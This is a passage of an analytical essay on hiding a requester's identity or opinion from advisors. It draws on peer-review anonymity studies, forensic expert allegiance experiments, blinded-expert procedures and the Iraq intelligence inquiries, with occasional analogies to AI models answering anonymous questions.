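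AI models can now help guess who wrote an anonymous paper. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (August 2026), Gloire and Mitra gave two models the title and abstract of a paper published after the models' training data ended, along with five possible authors. When the other four candidates worked on similar topics, the better model ranked the true author first 42% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Twenty graduate researchers were right 11% of the time on five papers each, which is worse than chance, so they are a poor baseline. The model's success rate rose to 69% when the other candidates came from unrelated fields, which left fewer plausible choices. A real reviewer would have to supply the shortlist, and when the models could name anyone, their answers were too inconsistent to analyse. However, both models were open and had training data from 2023 or earlier,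 and current ones may do better.

### Revealing the name on purpose

An institution that cannot guarantee anonymity can still decide when to disclose an identity. Murphy-Hill and colleagues gave reviewers a button that revealed the author, and reviewers used it in 47 of about 5,160 logged reviews, less than 1%. Some needed background that the code change did not include, and others wanted to contact the author. One needed to know who was gaining control over a piece of code, because the extension that hid authors' names had hidden that name too. At the end of the study, 52% of participants rated such a button essential. The researchers recommend including one, which they call a "break-the-glass" option.

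They also recommend showing the author's time zone from the start and revealing the author's name once the reviewer approves the change. The time zone helps a reviewer decide when to reply, and seeing the name afterward lets engineers keep up with their colleagues' work. Most participants also supported showing whether the author was on the reviewer's team and whether the author was certified in the language. They were more doubtful about showing seniority and years at the company. An intermediary could likewise pass on the facts an advisor needs and leave out the asker's rank.

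Anonymity had modest drawbacks at Google. Reviewers who could not see authors' names did not take significantly longer than those who could, but 48% of the 233 answers about drawbacks mentioned missing context, such as the reason for a change or how well the author knew the code. The experiment did not test whether anonymity reduced bias. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that even a reviewer who is 95% sure of the author may behave differently because of the remaining doubt, but they did not test this either.

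ITCS 2023 used a two-stage reveal for all its 235 submissions. Reviewers read papers without names, gave each a score from 1 to 5 and submitted their reviews. The system then showed them the authors' names, and they could change anything they had written. Programme committee members could also see other reviews at that point, which might have changed their minds, so Shah counted a committee member's review only if it was the first for that paper. This left 451 reviews, 90 by committee members and 361 by outside reviewers.

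After the names appeared, reviewers changed the score in 32 of these reviews (7.1%), with a median change of one point down. Changes in score were almost unrelated to the ranking of the authors' institutions. Reviewers also changed their self-rated expertise in 17 reviews (3.8%). They were slightly more likely to raise it when the authors' institution fitted their verdict, for example after recommending a paper that turned out to come from a leading department (correlation about 0.12, statistically significant).

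The names may not have caused all the score changes. Reviewers who had said they already knew who the authors were had little to learn from the reveal, but they still changed 6 of their 110 scores, or 5.5%. Those who had said they had no idea changed 19 of 254, or 7.5%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Some reviewers probably just reconsidered the paper.

The result agrees with the WSDM conference, where blind reviewers also rarely changed their scores after learning the names. Reviewers who saw the names from the start might have given different scores, so the result does not show that names have little influence. People may be reluctant to revise a judgment they have written down, and ITCS had told its reviewers that researchers would analyse their changes. This reluctance is useful if the aim is to keep status out of the first judgment, but it would be a drawback if the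 name told the reviewer something they needed to know. Shah also could not see the committee's discussions or changes to the text of the reviews, where names may have mattered more.

In a survey after the conference, some participants welcomed the arrangement because reviewers would be less tempted to look up authors if they knew they would soon see the names. Others objected that it let bias back in. One suggestion was to have reviewers score the quality of the result and their confidence that it was correct separately, and let them change only the confidence score after seeing the names. An author's record could then affect how much a reviewer trusted a long proof, but not how important they thought the result was.

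## Experiments that hide the client from the expert

A blinded expert witness, who writes an opinion without knowing which side asked for it, is the closest human parallel to an AI model that is not told who is asking. Hiding the client is meant to prevent the allegiance effect, the tendency of experts to favor the side they believe is paying them.

### Same files, different clients

In 2013, twenty US states let courts confine sex offenders after their prison sentences if experts judged them dangerous. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) describes an earlier study of 23 such cases in Texas, in which the prosecution's experts scored offenders much higher for psychopathy than the defence's experts did. But lawyers choose their own experts. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini,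 2014) distinguishes selection effects, which arise when lawyers hire people who already lean their way, from allegiance effects, which arise after the hiring. It is hard to separate the two using records of real cases.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues randomly assigned forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to a side in what the experts thought was a large legal case. The experts had received free training in two standard tests and, in return, agreed to come back and score offenders' files. On the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), an expert rates a person's traits and history from 0 to 40. Static-99R relies on simpler facts, such as age and earlier convictions.

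Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that 108 of the 118 people who took the training returned three weeks later. Each spent 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them he worked for the prosecution and the other half he worked for the defence. All then scored the same files, and only four guessed that the case was not real. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the lawyer made slightly slanted remarks, such as that not every sex offender is likely to offend again. The experts received $400, and the lawyer hinted at more paid work.

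On the three main files, experts who believed they worked for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than those who believed they worked for the defence. The largest effect had a d of 0.85, meaning that the gap between the two groups' averages was 0.85 times the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the client made no difference.

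Courts usually hear one expert from each side, so the researchers also compared every possible pair. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher than the defense expert's. Ordinary error should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3% of pairs. The usual cutoff for psychopathy on the PCL-R is 30, so a gap of this size can change how a court sees an offender.

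The effect was weaker on the Static-99R, which leaves less to judgment than the PCL-R. Short gives d values of 0.55 to 0.85 for the PCL-R and 0.14 to 0.42 for the Static-99R, where none was statistically significant. In 2016 McAuliff and Arter found something similar when 100 experts on children's testimony read a police interview with a five-year-old. The experts favoured their own side only when the interview was not blatantly flawed, although a Palo Alto University summary has the confusing title *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*. Even then, the bias appeared in what they planned to emphasise in court and did not significantly change how accurate they thought the child was or how they rated the interview.

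UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom* reports that not every expert in Murrie's experiment showed bias, but hardly any recognised it in themselves. Public employees suspected private practitioners of bias, and older experts suspected younger ones. Murrie told PBS's Frontline that he thinks the bias is unconscious (Childress, 2013, *Can Juries Rely on Forensic Experts?*). If he is right, appeals to experts' honesty will do little, and withholding the client's identity looks more promising.

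The experiment showed the bias but didn't test whether hiding the client would remove it. Every participant believed they worked for one side or the other, so nobody knows what scores they would have given without a client in mind. The files also had no correct scores. An expert who doesn't know which side is paying can't favour it, but may still be wrong. Suppose the right score for an offender is 28, prosecution experts average 28 and defence experts average 25. Hiding the client might bring everyone to 26.5, which would make the defence experts more accurate and the prosecution experts less accurate.

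The 15-minute meeting also revealed the client's side, conveyed the lawyer's opinion and raised the prospect of future work, the kind of incentive the yes-man model describes. Murrie and colleagues could not tell which of these influenced the experts. An intermediary who removed the client's name but passed on the lawyer's remarks might therefore prevent very little bias.

### The blinded-expert procedure

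Murrie suggested that courts could appoint experts themselves, since neither side would then be the client. American courts have rarely done so. *Blind Expertise* (Robertson, 2010) proposed the blinded-expert procedure as one that a lawyer could choose out of self-interest, without new laws or a judge's order. The lawyer pays the intermediary in advance, without having to tell the other side or the court. The intermediary picks the expert, for example at random from a list of competent people, pays the fee and passes on the lawyer's file without naming the client. The expert confirms that the file has enough information before writing the report. A lawyer who dislikes the report can keep it private and settle, or hire an ordinary expert.

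Choosing an expert at random and hiding the client from the expert solve different problems. Lawyers often know in advance what an expert will conclude. Robertson cites a study of doctors who frequently testified about birth injuries to the nervous system, in which only 21% came close to working equally often for each side. A lawyer who could pick a doctor who usually testified for their side would get the desired opinion even if the doctor didn't know who was paying. Similarly, a leader who chooses an AI model known to share their politics gains little by asking it anonymously.

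The procedure depends heavily on the file, which the client's own lawyer assembles. A lawyer who leaves out an awkward fact can steer even an expert who doesn't know who the client is, and the expert will object only if the gap is noticeable. The selection of facts may also reveal who the client is. The client is usually one of two parties, so even a random guess will be right about half the time.

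### Shopping for a favourable opinion

A lawyer who dislikes the first report might ask for another. If one in five qualified experts would support the lawyer's side, consulting five at random instead of one raises the chance of finding a supportive expert from 20% to about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). Jurors who heard only from a supportive expert would think the field agreed with the lawyer.

Robertson answers this with a conditional disclosure rule. A side that presents a blinded opinion must also disclose every other one it obtained on the same question, so the jury would learn about the four experts who disagreed. A side that presents no blinded opinion does not have to disclose any. Robertson argues that existing rules already imply this, because a lawyer who uses one such report gives up the right to keep the others confidential. The Civil Jury Project describes a stricter version, in which the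 lawyer cannot get a second blinded opinion and the intermediary certifies in writing that it consulted only one expert.

Under either version, a lawyer can still withhold an unfavourable blinded report and hire a friendly expert in the usual way. This makes the procedure attractive to lawyers, but it also means the jury may never see the first report.

The law professor Jonah Gelbach raised a different objection. If jurors know that experts often overlook negligence but rarely see it where there is none, one report that finds negligence and one that does not would still favour the patient. A patient's lawyer whose first report was unfavourable would therefore have a reason to ask for a second. Robertson replies that such error rates are seldom known for the opinions courts usually hear, such as a doctor's view of whether a colleague met the standard of care. They agree that full disclosure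 would keep the jury from being misled but disagree about how often lawyers would ask for a second report.

Robertson also relies on the cost of shopping for a favorable expert. Experts and lawyers each charge hundreds of dollars an hour, and every new expert has to learn the case. Asking an AI model again costs almost nothing. A leader could ask it the same anonymous question twenty times and keep the most welcome answer, and blinding alone would not prevent this.

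A leader who asks for advice has no jury to convince, so part of the reason for the procedure is gone. The Civil Jury Project lists one use that fits a leader better. A lawyer can get a confidential blinded opinion on whether a case is worth pursuing before spending months on it. At that stage the client wants an honest answer and has less reason to shop around for a favorable one.

### Whether jurors believe blinded experts

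*The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (Robertson and Yokum, 2012) tested whether blinding would benefit lawyers. A national sample of 275 mock jurors watched a video of a staged medical malpractice trial with a medical expert on each side. The researchers randomly blinded the patient's expert, the doctor's expert or neither. Some jurors also heard the judge explain what blinding meant.

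Jurors found blinded experts more credible, whichever side the experts testified for. A blinded expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for that expert's side and shifted damages by more than $100,000. Without a blinded expert, 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent. If a blinded expert exactly doubled the odds, that share would rise to about 63% when the expert testified against the doctor and fall to about 30% when the expert testified for the doctor. Lawyers could benefit from using a blinded expert even when the judge gave no special explanation.

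The experiment measured persuasion. The story described negligent care, so a blinded expert moved jurors toward the right verdict when testifying for the patient and away from it when testifying for the doctor. If blinding makes experts more accurate, blinded experts in real cases would be on the right side more often than they were in the experiment. If it doesn't, the "blinded" label makes people more confident in testimony that is no better. Similarly, a leader who knows that an AI model wasn't told who was asking might trust its answer too much.

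### The RAND experiment

Some earlier studies had compared blinded and unblinded experts in realistic conditions. In 2004 Gitlin and colleagues found that radiologists working for plaintiffs in asbestos cases saw signs of disease in chest X-rays far more often than blinded radiologists did. But the plaintiffs' lawyers may have chosen radiologists who tended to see disease, so allegiance may not explain the whole difference. Dror and colleagues gave fingerprint examiners pairs of prints they had previously judged to match, and told them that the match was known to be false. Most changed their verdicts. The experiment shows the influence of a suggested answer, whoever the client is.

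Wong, Aharoni and colleagues (2015), in *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice*, ran a more direct test at the research organisation RAND, with funding from the US Department of Justice. To measure accuracy as well as disagreement, they used a question with a correct answer. They invented a theft of company secrets and asked how likely it was that the defendant had used a certain stairwell. About 10% of the people in the building had used it. Facial recognition software flagged the defendant. The software flagged 99% of the people who had used the stairwell and wrongly flagged 11% of those who had not.

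The answer is 50%. Out of 1,000 people in the building, 100 used the stairwell, and the software flags 99 of them. It also flags 99 of the 900 who did not, so only half of the flagged people used the stairwell. Many people answer 99% because they overlook how few people used it.

The researchers invited members of nine scientific societies to complete an online questionnaire, and 580 people did. More than half had served as expert witnesses. The researchers randomly told them that they were working for the prosecution or the defence, or did not say which side had hired them. About half answered the question on their own first. The others first read that a panel of 12 scientists had unanimously agreed on 50%.

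Before seeing the panel's answer, 88% of respondents were wrong. The most common answer was 10%, which repeats the share of people who used the stairwell, and about 30% gave answers from 85% to 100%. Wong and colleagues measured error as the distance from 50 in either direction, adjusting for respondents' gender.

| What the expert knew about the client | Average error, own answer | Average error, panel's answer seen first |
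|---|---|---|
| Working for the defence | 32.6 points | 28.3 points |
| Side not stated | 33.6 points | 28.9 points |
| Working for the prosecution | 34.8 points | 33.3 points |

The results show at most a modest allegiance effect. Overall, prosecution experts were about 3.7 points further from the right answer than defence experts. This difference was just significant at the usual threshold in one statistical test and just short of it in a more cautious one. The evidence weakened further when the researchers excluded 98 people who had answered 10% and seemed to have misunderstood the question.

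Blinded experts did no better than defence experts, but their errors were about 2.8 points smaller than prosecution experts' errors. The second difference has a standard error of 1.7, so the true difference could be anything from a slight disadvantage to an improvement of about 6 points. Blinding may therefore have an effect, but the experiment rules out a large gain in accuracy on this question. Among people who answered on their own, the blinded group's average error was almost exactly midway between those of the other two groups.

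### Why blinding made so little difference

The respondents did worse than chance, since someone who picked a number from 0 to 100 at random would be 25 points off on average. Their error had little to do with the client and came mostly from mistakes about probability, which blinding cannot correct. Respondents who had worked as expert witnesses were nearly six points less accurate than those who had not.

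Respondents also had little exposure to the client. They read a short story online and took an average of 18 minutes to complete the questionnaire. In Murrie and colleagues' experiment, the experts met a lawyer in person, were paid for the job and hoped for more. Wong and colleagues suggest that allegiance may need strong cues of this kind. If naming the client hardly biases people, hiding the client can do little to reduce bias.

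The researchers' measure of error may have concealed some bias. If working for the prosecution raised everyone's estimate, an expert who moved from 10% to 30% would come 20 points closer to the right answer, while one who moved from 80% to 95% would end up 15 points further away. Half of the unaided answers were 25% or lower, so a pull toward the prosecution would have made many respondents look more accurate. Comparing the average answers in each direction would be a better test of allegiance.

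Wong and colleagues offer another explanation. The software's result favoured the prosecution, so defence experts had reason to look for weaknesses in it. If this made them think as carefully as blinded experts did, hiding the client would help only experts on the side that the evidence already favours. The small differences in the table fit this explanation but cannot establish it. Similarly, an advisor who knows that the asker's position is weak might look harder for problems.

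Murrie's experts worked on a task that left plenty of room for bias but had no right answer, while RAND's task had a right answer but left little room for bias. A better test would have both a right answer and room for bias. Researchers could, for example, ask experts to predict reoffending from the files of offenders released years ago, whose later records are known. Some experts would believe they worked for the prosecution, some would believe they worked for the defence, and some would not know which side they worked for.

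### The anonymous panel

The panel's answer did reduce errors in the RAND experiment. People who saw it before answering were about 3.5 points closer to 50 than those who didn't. People who gave their own answer first, and could then change it, reduced their average error from 33.7 points to 27.7. Only the second improvement remained when the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the question.

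The panel consisted of 12 RAND researchers with doctorates in fields such as psychology, economics and statistics. Each wrote an answer and an explanation without knowing who else was taking part. A coordinator then sent everyone all the explanations, right and wrong, with the names removed. This is a version of the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the mid-twentieth century to combine expert forecasts. Ten panelists were right in the first round. The other two corrected themselves in the second, one persuaded by the others' arguments and one without referring to them.

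Anonymity may have kept the panelists from deferring to senior colleagues, but the researchers did not compare this panel with one whose members knew each other's names. The procedure also had little to improve, since 10 of the 12 panelists started with the right answer.

Comparing the panel with blinding is also unfair, because the panel told respondents the correct answer while blinding only withheld a fact. A panel that had confidently agreed on 99% might have spread the mistake. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have given in to social pressure without understanding the solution. Many were not persuaded at all. Even after reading that 12 scientists agreed on 50%, the average respondent remained nearly 30 points away from that answer.

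### Neutral clients, reminders and checklists

More recent experiments have tried to reduce allegiance without hiding the client. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, recruited 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to assess an ambiguous accusation of child sexual abuse. They told each participant, at random, that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. Each participant received a letter setting out the client's position, and the court's letter was balanced.

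Half of the participants used a structured method from intelligence analysis. They listed the evidence in a grid, marked whether each item fitted each of three explanations, and favoured the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method made no significant difference. Participants working for the defence cited more evidence that cast doubt on the accusation than those working for the victim's lawyer. They also rated the accusation less credible, at about 20 out of 100 compared with 27, but differences of this size among the three groups could be due to chance. The researchers had planned for at least 206 participants, so they may have missed small effects.

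The court's experts fell between the other two groups in the evidence they cited and did not differ significantly from either. Their results show how experts behave with a neutral client, not an unknown one, because they knew they worked for the court and the letter had alerted them to both sides of the case.

Other remedies have also shown little benefit. Sauerland and colleagues found that letters from the defence or the prosecution swayed people playing experts, and that asking them to consider evidence on both sides did not remove the effect. Arbiyah and colleagues used the same letters and found no allegiance effect, so learning who the client is does not always produce one. Short reminded students of an expert's duty to be impartial and found no improvement, though with 38 participants the experiment could have detected only a very large one.

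Short's other experiment shows that people without a client do not always give estimates midway between the two sides. In it, 82 students read a police interrogation in which the officer used questionable tactics to get a confession. Some also read messages from a prosecution or defence lawyer and a report by that side's expert. The defence group put the likelihood of guilt at 44% on average, the prosecution group at 66%, and the group that read only the interrogation at 65%. The defence's material may have misled its readers, or it may have drawn their attention to a real problem that the others overlooked. Because they had also read an expert's conclusion, the gap may be due to ordinary persuasion as much as loyalty to a side.

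A leader's opinion may likewise come with a reason the advisor needs, such as a suspicion that an informant spoke under pressure. An intermediary would have to pass on the reason without the opinion, which is harder than removing both.

Experts can also bring biases of their own. Neal's 2016 paper *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* surveyed 206 American forensic psychologists. According to Short's summary, 68% would accept a death penalty case from either side or the court, while 9% would work only for the defence. Those who supported the death penalty less were more likely to refuse to work for the prosecution. Robertson's requirement that experts be willing to testify for either side would exclude the most committed, but the rest would still have their views. Choosing experts at random keeps a client from exploiting those views, though any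 one expert may still be far from the average. Similarly, an AI model that leans one way on a subject will do so whether or not it knows who is asking.

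## Cases from intelligence analysis and leaders' briefings

The evidence on advisors who know their leader's opinions comes mainly from official inquiries, memoirs and historians, because nobody can assign analysts to presidents at random. Much of it concerns American intelligence agencies, whose readers have strong views and power over the agencies' staff and budgets.

### How a question reaches an analyst

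Much of an analyst's work begins with incoming reports rather than a question. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), software gives each analyst a daily file of new reports on their subject, and the analyst looks for anything that policymakers should know. Analysts know their likely reader from the start, because the CIA writes mainly for the White House, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) for the secretary of defense, and the State Department's intelligence bureau for the secretary of state.

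The president's officials, members of Congress and military commanders can request a National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the joint judgment of all the U.S. intelligence agencies. Officials then draw up terms of reference, which list the questions the estimate should answer. A national intelligence officer, the senior official for a subject or region, manages the drafting. The agencies argue over the draft, and an agency that still disagrees can say so in a footnote.

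In September 2002 four senators asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons because Congress was about to debate going to war. The introductory note to the finished estimate listed the CIA's director, George Tenet, as the requester. Replacing the senators' names with an intermediary's looks like a formality, because at least one of their letters was unclassified and anyone working to the three-week deadline could see what the estimate was for.

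Other requests passed through several offices. In the winter before the Iraq war, White House staff asked the CIA's executive suite for a draft on Iraq's links to terrorism for a public presentation, and the request was passed to the agency's Counterterrorist Center. By the final weeks, the analysts were working directly with Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who was to give the speech, on everything from its substance to his personal dislikes.

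In the committee's account of the routine, no one removes the requester's name before a question reaches an analyst, though an agency may have done this informally or in secret. The terms of reference come closest to such a step, since the officials who write them could leave out the requester's opinion, but their purpose is to define the question.

A request can also get lost between offices. In July 2002 the Senate committee's chairman had already sent a letter asking for an estimate that would cover Iraq's weapons. President George W. Bush's commission on the intelligence failure, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, reported in 2005 that the CIA's congressional office had not passed the letter to the officers responsible for the subject. One of them said he could have started in July and avoided much of the rush.

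### Rules in place of blinding

American intelligence agencies expect analysts to resist the influence of leaders whose opinions they know. A 2004 law required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is objective and independent of political considerations. The resulting rules are in an ODNI directive, *ICD 203*. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, they date from 2007, and the director reapproved them in 2015 and 2023. The directive forbids analysts to slant an assessment in favour of a particular audience, agenda or policy, and requires them to use "practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias." Hiding a reader's opinion from analysts would be one such mechanism, but it is impossible once they have heard it.

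The other safeguard is an ombudsman. In 1992 the CIA created an ombudsman for politicization, who hears complaints about slanted analysis in confidence and reports to the director. As ODNI's *Objectivity* notes, the 2007 standards also set out the role of an ombudsman for all the agencies. An ombudsman usually acts after a complaint, and so depends on people noticing bias, which hardly any of Murrie's forensic experts did in their own work.

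### What the Iraq inquiries found

The October 2002 estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, searchers found no stockpiles of these weapons and no active nuclear programme. The Senate committee and the Robb–Silberman commission both asked whether the administration had pushed analysts toward these conclusions.

The committee's staff interviewed more than 200 people, and its chairman, Pat Roberts, repeatedly invited officials to come forward. No analyst reported changing a judgment on Iraq under pressure. Vice President Dick Cheney visited the CIA five to eight times between September 2001 and February 2003. The committee found no evidence that he meant the visits as pressure or that analysts who briefed him on Iraq's weapons took them that way. The commission likewise concluded that political pressure had not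 changed any analytic judgment.

Analysts nevertheless knew what their readers thought. A senior CIA weapons analyst who attended several of the meetings with Cheney said there was "no question they had a point of view," though he added that nobody tried to make the analysts adopt it. A DIA analyst told the committee that his colleagues generally understood which assessments the Pentagon's civilian leaders would welcome. He could not name a paper on Iraq that this knowledge had changed, but he described a briefing in which he said that Israeli forces had "assassinated" terrorist leaders and a Pentagon official objected that the word was sensitive. The analyst later brought in articles from three Hebrew journals that used the same word, but he never used it in a briefing again.

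Leaders also conveyed their views by asking the same thing repeatedly. In 2002 a CIA analyst complained to the ombudsman about a paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda. Of the about 24 people the ombudsman interviewed, about half a dozen mentioned pressure from the administration, and several others implied it. Yet when he asked whether anyone had pushed them toward conclusions they were uncomfortable with, all of them emphatically said no. Some thought the constant requests to look again wasted their time, while others found them reasonable because the questions had led analysts to information they had missed. Staff who delivered the CIA's work to policymakers thought the agency's first answers had been "reflexive, pat and inadequate." Keeping the policymakers' reactions from the analysts would have spared them some pressure but also deprived them of criticism that improved their work.

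The analysts' denials are good evidence that nobody openly ordered them to change a conclusion, but weaker evidence about subtler influence. Roberts questioned some of them at a closed hearing that senior officials from their agencies also attended, where admitting they had slanted a judgment would have been awkward. Even in private, the analysts could have reported only the influence they noticed.

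### What the critics reply

Paul Pillar, the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, argued that the inquiries had looked for the wrong thing by, in effect, asking analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms. In *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, a public interview with the Council on Foreign Relations from 2006, he described less obvious kinds of influence. Officials' questions could draw staff toward evidence for the case the officials wanted to make. Dozens of analysts could each choose slightly stronger words without realising it. Managers could let welcome drafts through review more easily than unwelcome ones, to avoid putting unpleasant papers on a policymaker's desk.

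The commission had noticed that managers treated drafts unequally, and CIA weapons analysts described managers who rewarded judgments that fitted the common view and discouraged those that did not. In a 2004 staff survey, 17% of analysts in the weapons centre said that managers with strong views made it hard to publish opposing ones. The figure was 23% across the CIA's analytic branch, so the problem was not limited to Iraq. Analysts who did not know the president's opinion would still be exposed to pressure from their managers' views.

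Questions can distort analysis even if every analyst is honest. Suppose Iraq and al-Qaeda had no working relationship, and each unreliable report had a 5% chance of seeming to show one. An analyst who checked 30 such reports would have about a 79% chance of finding at least one apparent link (1 − 0.95³⁰). So analysts who keep searching because officials keep asking will probably find something, and they may spend little time looking for evidence against a link if nobody asks for it. An intermediary who removed the officials' names would not prevent this, because analysts could still tell from the number and direction of the questions what somebody hoped to hear.

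Joshua Rovner, a political scientist, treats repeated questioning as indirect politicization, in which leaders signal the answer they want without demanding it. His main evidence, in FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), is when the assessments of Iraq's weapons changed. Until mid-2002, analysts who suspected that Iraq had kept some banned weapons were candid about how little they knew. Then administration officials began pressing for support, and the assessments became more alarming and had fewer caveats. Earlier estimates had never put Iraq's chemical stockpile above 100 tons. The October estimate gave a range of 100 to 500 tons, and the higher figure was based on the stockpile's size before the 1991 Gulf War, not on new information.

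Timing alone cannot establish the cause. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004), which compared the same assessments, concluded that the shift "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. The September 11 attacks had also made analysts afraid of missing a threat, and the Senate committee blamed this fear for some of their boldness about terrorist links. Haste may have added to the problem, since the estimate was assembled from existing papers without the usual review by outside experts. These causes could all have operated at once.

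The inquiries also had political limits. The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reported that Democrats on the Senate committee disagreed with its finding on pressure. Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat, told reporters that the report defined pressure too narrowly. He said the CIA's ombudsman had described the "hammering on analysts" as worse than anything he had seen in 32 years of service (PBS, 2004). The commission wrote that it was "not authorized to investigate" how policymakers had used the intelligence, a passage that the liberal watchdog Media Matters (2006) quoted against commentators who treated the report as an exoneration. The Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation* includes the views of critics who thought this gap made the conclusions doubtful from the start. Slate pointed out that the commissioners needed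 both the agencies and the president to accept their reforms, which gave them little reason to accuse either of politicization.

Roberts replied that his committee had interviewed Pillar along with more than 200 others, and that Pillar had not mentioned pressure at the time, according to the Washington Examiner's *(Update) “Politicized” Intelligence and the CIA*. Pillar claimed that the influence was too diffuse for such interviews to reveal, so this objection is weaker than it would be if he had claimed that officials gave orders. His claim is plausible but hard to disprove. The dispute continues partly because people define politicization differently, according to War on the Rocks.

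Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the failure, proposed a better test. In a reply quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, he wrote that if politicization explained the assessments, they should have converged with the administration's preferences on every subject. They did not. *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), a review by four former intelligence officials, compares the two main issues.

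| | Banned weapons | Links to al-Qaeda |
|---|---|---|
| What the administration believed or argued | Iraq had the weapons, and the threat was growing | Iraq and al-Qaeda were cooperating |
| What analysts already thought | Iraq had probably kept some weapons | They had no close working relationship |
| What analysts concluded under heavy questioning | The weapons existed and the programmes were expanding | There were contacts, but still no working relationship |
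| How the conclusion held up | Badly wrong | Largely accurate |

Analysts knew the leaders' view on both weapons and al-Qaeda, but their conclusions matched it only where they already agreed. Kerr and colleagues describe analysts searching exhaustively and repeatedly for links to al-Qaeda without giving up their conclusion. James Wirtz, another scholar of intelligence, told Defense Media Network that he had found no evidence of politicization in the weapons estimate, though he thought officials had pressed for evidence on al-Qaeda. Even Pillar, in his Council on Foreign Relations interview, thought that without political influence the judgments about weapons would have differed in emphasis and wording but not fundamentally.

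This is evidence against the idea that analysts simply repeat what leaders want to hear, but it covers only two issues, which differed in more than the leaders' preferences. Analysts might have questioned their assumption about weapons if leaders had not shared it. But Kerr and colleagues think reviewing that assumption would have been unlikely to change judgments that analysts had held so firmly for so long. If they are right, hiding the leaders' view would not have helped.

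Blinding would also have made little difference if the leaders had already made up their minds. In an article that the Carnegie Endowment (2006) excerpted, Pillar argued that the decision to invade came from a wish to reshape Middle Eastern politics, not from intelligence on weapons.

However, blinding could have left a clearer record. In August 2002 two officials from a Pentagon policy office joined a meeting at which analysts were revising a paper on Iraq and terrorism. They mostly objected to its tone and to what they saw as too many qualifications. The eight participants the Senate committee interviewed agreed that the officials received no special treatment, and the committee concluded that the paper's judgments did not change. But nobody had recorded the meeting, and the CIA could not say which edits came from whom. With a two-stage reveal, the agencies would have stored a version written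 before the officials spoke, and the committee could have compared it with the final one.

### How staff filter bad news

The writers of the President's Daily Brief know the president's identity, rank and interests. The commission described one result. Replies to a senior official's follow-up questions usually went out in the same format as the original item, so an official with an intense interest in one topic could generate a series of items, and other readers might take the volume as a sign of the topic's importance. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) quotes the commission's remark that the daily reports seemed to be "selling" intelligence to keep "the First Customer" interested. Writers who want to hold a president's attention may exaggerate even if they don't know which conclusion he prefers.

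Kerr and colleagues think that close personal contact with leaders, without the formal qualifications of written papers, probably made intelligence analysts' conclusions sound more certain than the facts allowed. Editing removed qualifications such as "we judge" and "we assess" from the CIA's public paper on Iraq's weapons, which also played down disagreements between agencies.

A small bias at each level of management can produce a large distortion. Suppose analysts write 100 welcome papers and 100 unwelcome ones, and four successive managers each pass on 95% of the welcome papers and 80% of the unwelcome ones. The leader receives about 81 welcome papers and 41 unwelcome ones, so good news seems twice as common as bad, and the leader cannot see what is missing.

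Managers may not be able to judge what they pass on. The Senate committee found that the person who approved a paper often had not read the reports behind it. Senior analysts' papers might receive only light editing, so one person's opinion could reach the president without a check by an equally expert colleague. Unwelcome information was harder to pass on. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, spent months trying to follow up reports from Naji Sabri, Iraq's foreign minister, whom French intelligence had recruited. Sabri reported through go-betweens that Iraq had no mobile biological weapons facilities. According to Rovner's account for FPRI, headquarters refused one of Drumheller's subordinates a meeting about the new information, and somebody there told him the matter was no longer about intelligence but about regime change.

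Staff can filter news in this way without being dishonest, because they soon learn from experience which papers cause trouble. *The Limits of Intelligence*, in The Wilson Quarterly, summarises Jervis as saying that presidents need intelligence that will help them sell a policy, and need to feel that one policy is clearly better than the others. Even good news can therefore be unwelcome. The CIA told President Lyndon Johnson that a communist victory in Vietnam would not necessarily bring down other countries in the region, which weakened his main argument for fighting there.

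Intermediaries could also protect advisors by hiding their identities from leaders. A State Department analyst told the Senate committee about an email he had sent to the CIA objecting to a draft speech on Cuba's biological weapons. The under secretary of state who planned to give the speech obtained the email, called the analyst in and berated him. Months later the under secretary asked for the analyst to be taken off the subject. The analyst kept his job and said he had not changed his assessment, but his supervisors told him to limit his contact with the under secretary's office. If the objection had reached the under secretary without a name, as a reviewer's report reaches an author, he would have had nobody to call in. An AI model has no career to protect, so this benefit matters mainly for human advisors.

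Rovner warns in the FPRI essay that intelligence agencies which withdraw from policymaking to protect their objectivity can end up with no influence. Leaders who never talk to analysts may fall back on their instincts or on friends, and analysts may spend their time on questions that nobody needs answered.

### Leaders who hold back their views

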